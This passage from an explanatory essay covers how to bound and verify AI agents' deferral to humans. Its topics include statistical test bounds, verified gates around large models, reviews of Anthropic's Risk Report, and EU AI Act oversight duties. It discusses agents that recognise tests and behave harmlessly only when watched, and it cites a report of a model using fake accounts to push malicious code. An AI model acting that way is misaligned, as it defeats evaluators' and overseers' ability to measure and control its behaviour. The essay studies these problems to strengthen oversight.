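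Testing is also less informative if an agent behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose an agent takes no harmful actions in 3,000 tests, which would normally support an upper limit of 0.1% on its rate of harmful actions, at 95% confidence. If it recognised 90% of the tests and was harmless in those for that reason, only the other 300 show how it would behave in use, and its rate there could be as high as 1%. Developers don't know what share of the tests an agent recognises. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

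A proof of deferral wouldn't have this weakness, because it covers every input in the region, whether or not the input looks like a test. But an agent's input includes everything it has read and done so far, so the region would have to include every possible history. Nobody can currently verify a large model over such a region.

Irreversible actions are mainly a problem for the statistical guarantee, which counts a mistaken bank transfer the same as a wrong tap that the user can undo. One solution is to set a separate error limit for irreversible actions, but if even one failure is unacceptable, the agent should ask the user before every such action.

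### The evidence for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models currently offer neither kind of guarantee for their models' behaviour as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) is low. The argument has eight main claims, graded in words, including that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". The report treats irreversible threats separately, and lists as a limitation that a model may recognise tests without this being detected. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the risk from misalignment was previously rated "very low".

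A phrase such as "very unlikely" has no sample size, no $\delta$ and no input region, so it is hard to say what result would refute it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the report for the evaluation organisation METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that becomes weaker as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

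METR's reviews of another section, on the risks of AI automating research, show that small choices can matter a lot. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier report for relying on a survey with too few respondents and for counting a missing answer as a "no". Based on evidence from outside the report, it still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

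Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders can verify or falsify. The guarantees for deferral can't solve these problems, but they could support narrower claims about, for example, how often an agent asks a human before taking a listed kind of action.

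### Verifying a small gate around a large model

A developer can verify a small gate that the large model's actions pass through, instead of the model itself. Many agents act through software tools, so a proposed payment reaches the gate as a few fields, such as the amount and the recipient. The region can then consist of ranges again, such as all payments above €100. If the gate is a small network that scores these fields, a verifier may be able to prove that it refers every payment in the region to a person. For a region this simple, as for the infants, a plain rule works just as well.

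Either way, the developer can claim that the system defers to a person before every action whose description reaches the gate and falls in the region. The claim holds regardless of the large model's goals or whether it has detected a test, as long as the description is accurate and the gate actually runs. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months.

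The method works less well for agents that operate a screen. A tap at a given position may mean "Cancel" or "Confirm Transfer", depending on what the screen shows, so CORA's Guardian has to read the screen, which requires billions of parameters. A verifier could easily check that the system compares the Guardian's score with the threshold correctly, but not that every dangerous tap gets a high score. A small gate that reads a large model's internal values has a similar limitation. A proof can cover a range of those values, but the large model determines which messages produce them.

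The hospital's division of inputs also works for agents with structured tools. The developer can make the system defer to a human before every irreversible kind of action and use a statistical bound for all other actions.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so the list would cover the hospital's network. A general phone agent isn't on the list unless somebody intends it for a listed use.

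These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains Article 14 will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products, which may apply if the hospital's network counts as part of a medical device.

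Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it doesn't specify which cases the system must hand over or require verified deferral. A network that provably deferred on every infant in $R$ would still violate it if clinicians couldn't overrule the network's other answers. The Act comes closest to requiring an unconditional handover for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, but it doesn't require a proof there either.

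The statistical guarantee has a closer counterpart in Article 9, which requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Article 15 also requires appropriate accuracy. But the Act sets no error rate, confidence level or sample size, so a provider could choose a threshold and meet it on a small test without computing any bound. The technical standards meant to turn these duties into concrete procedures are still being prepared, and they could specify how strong the evidence must be.
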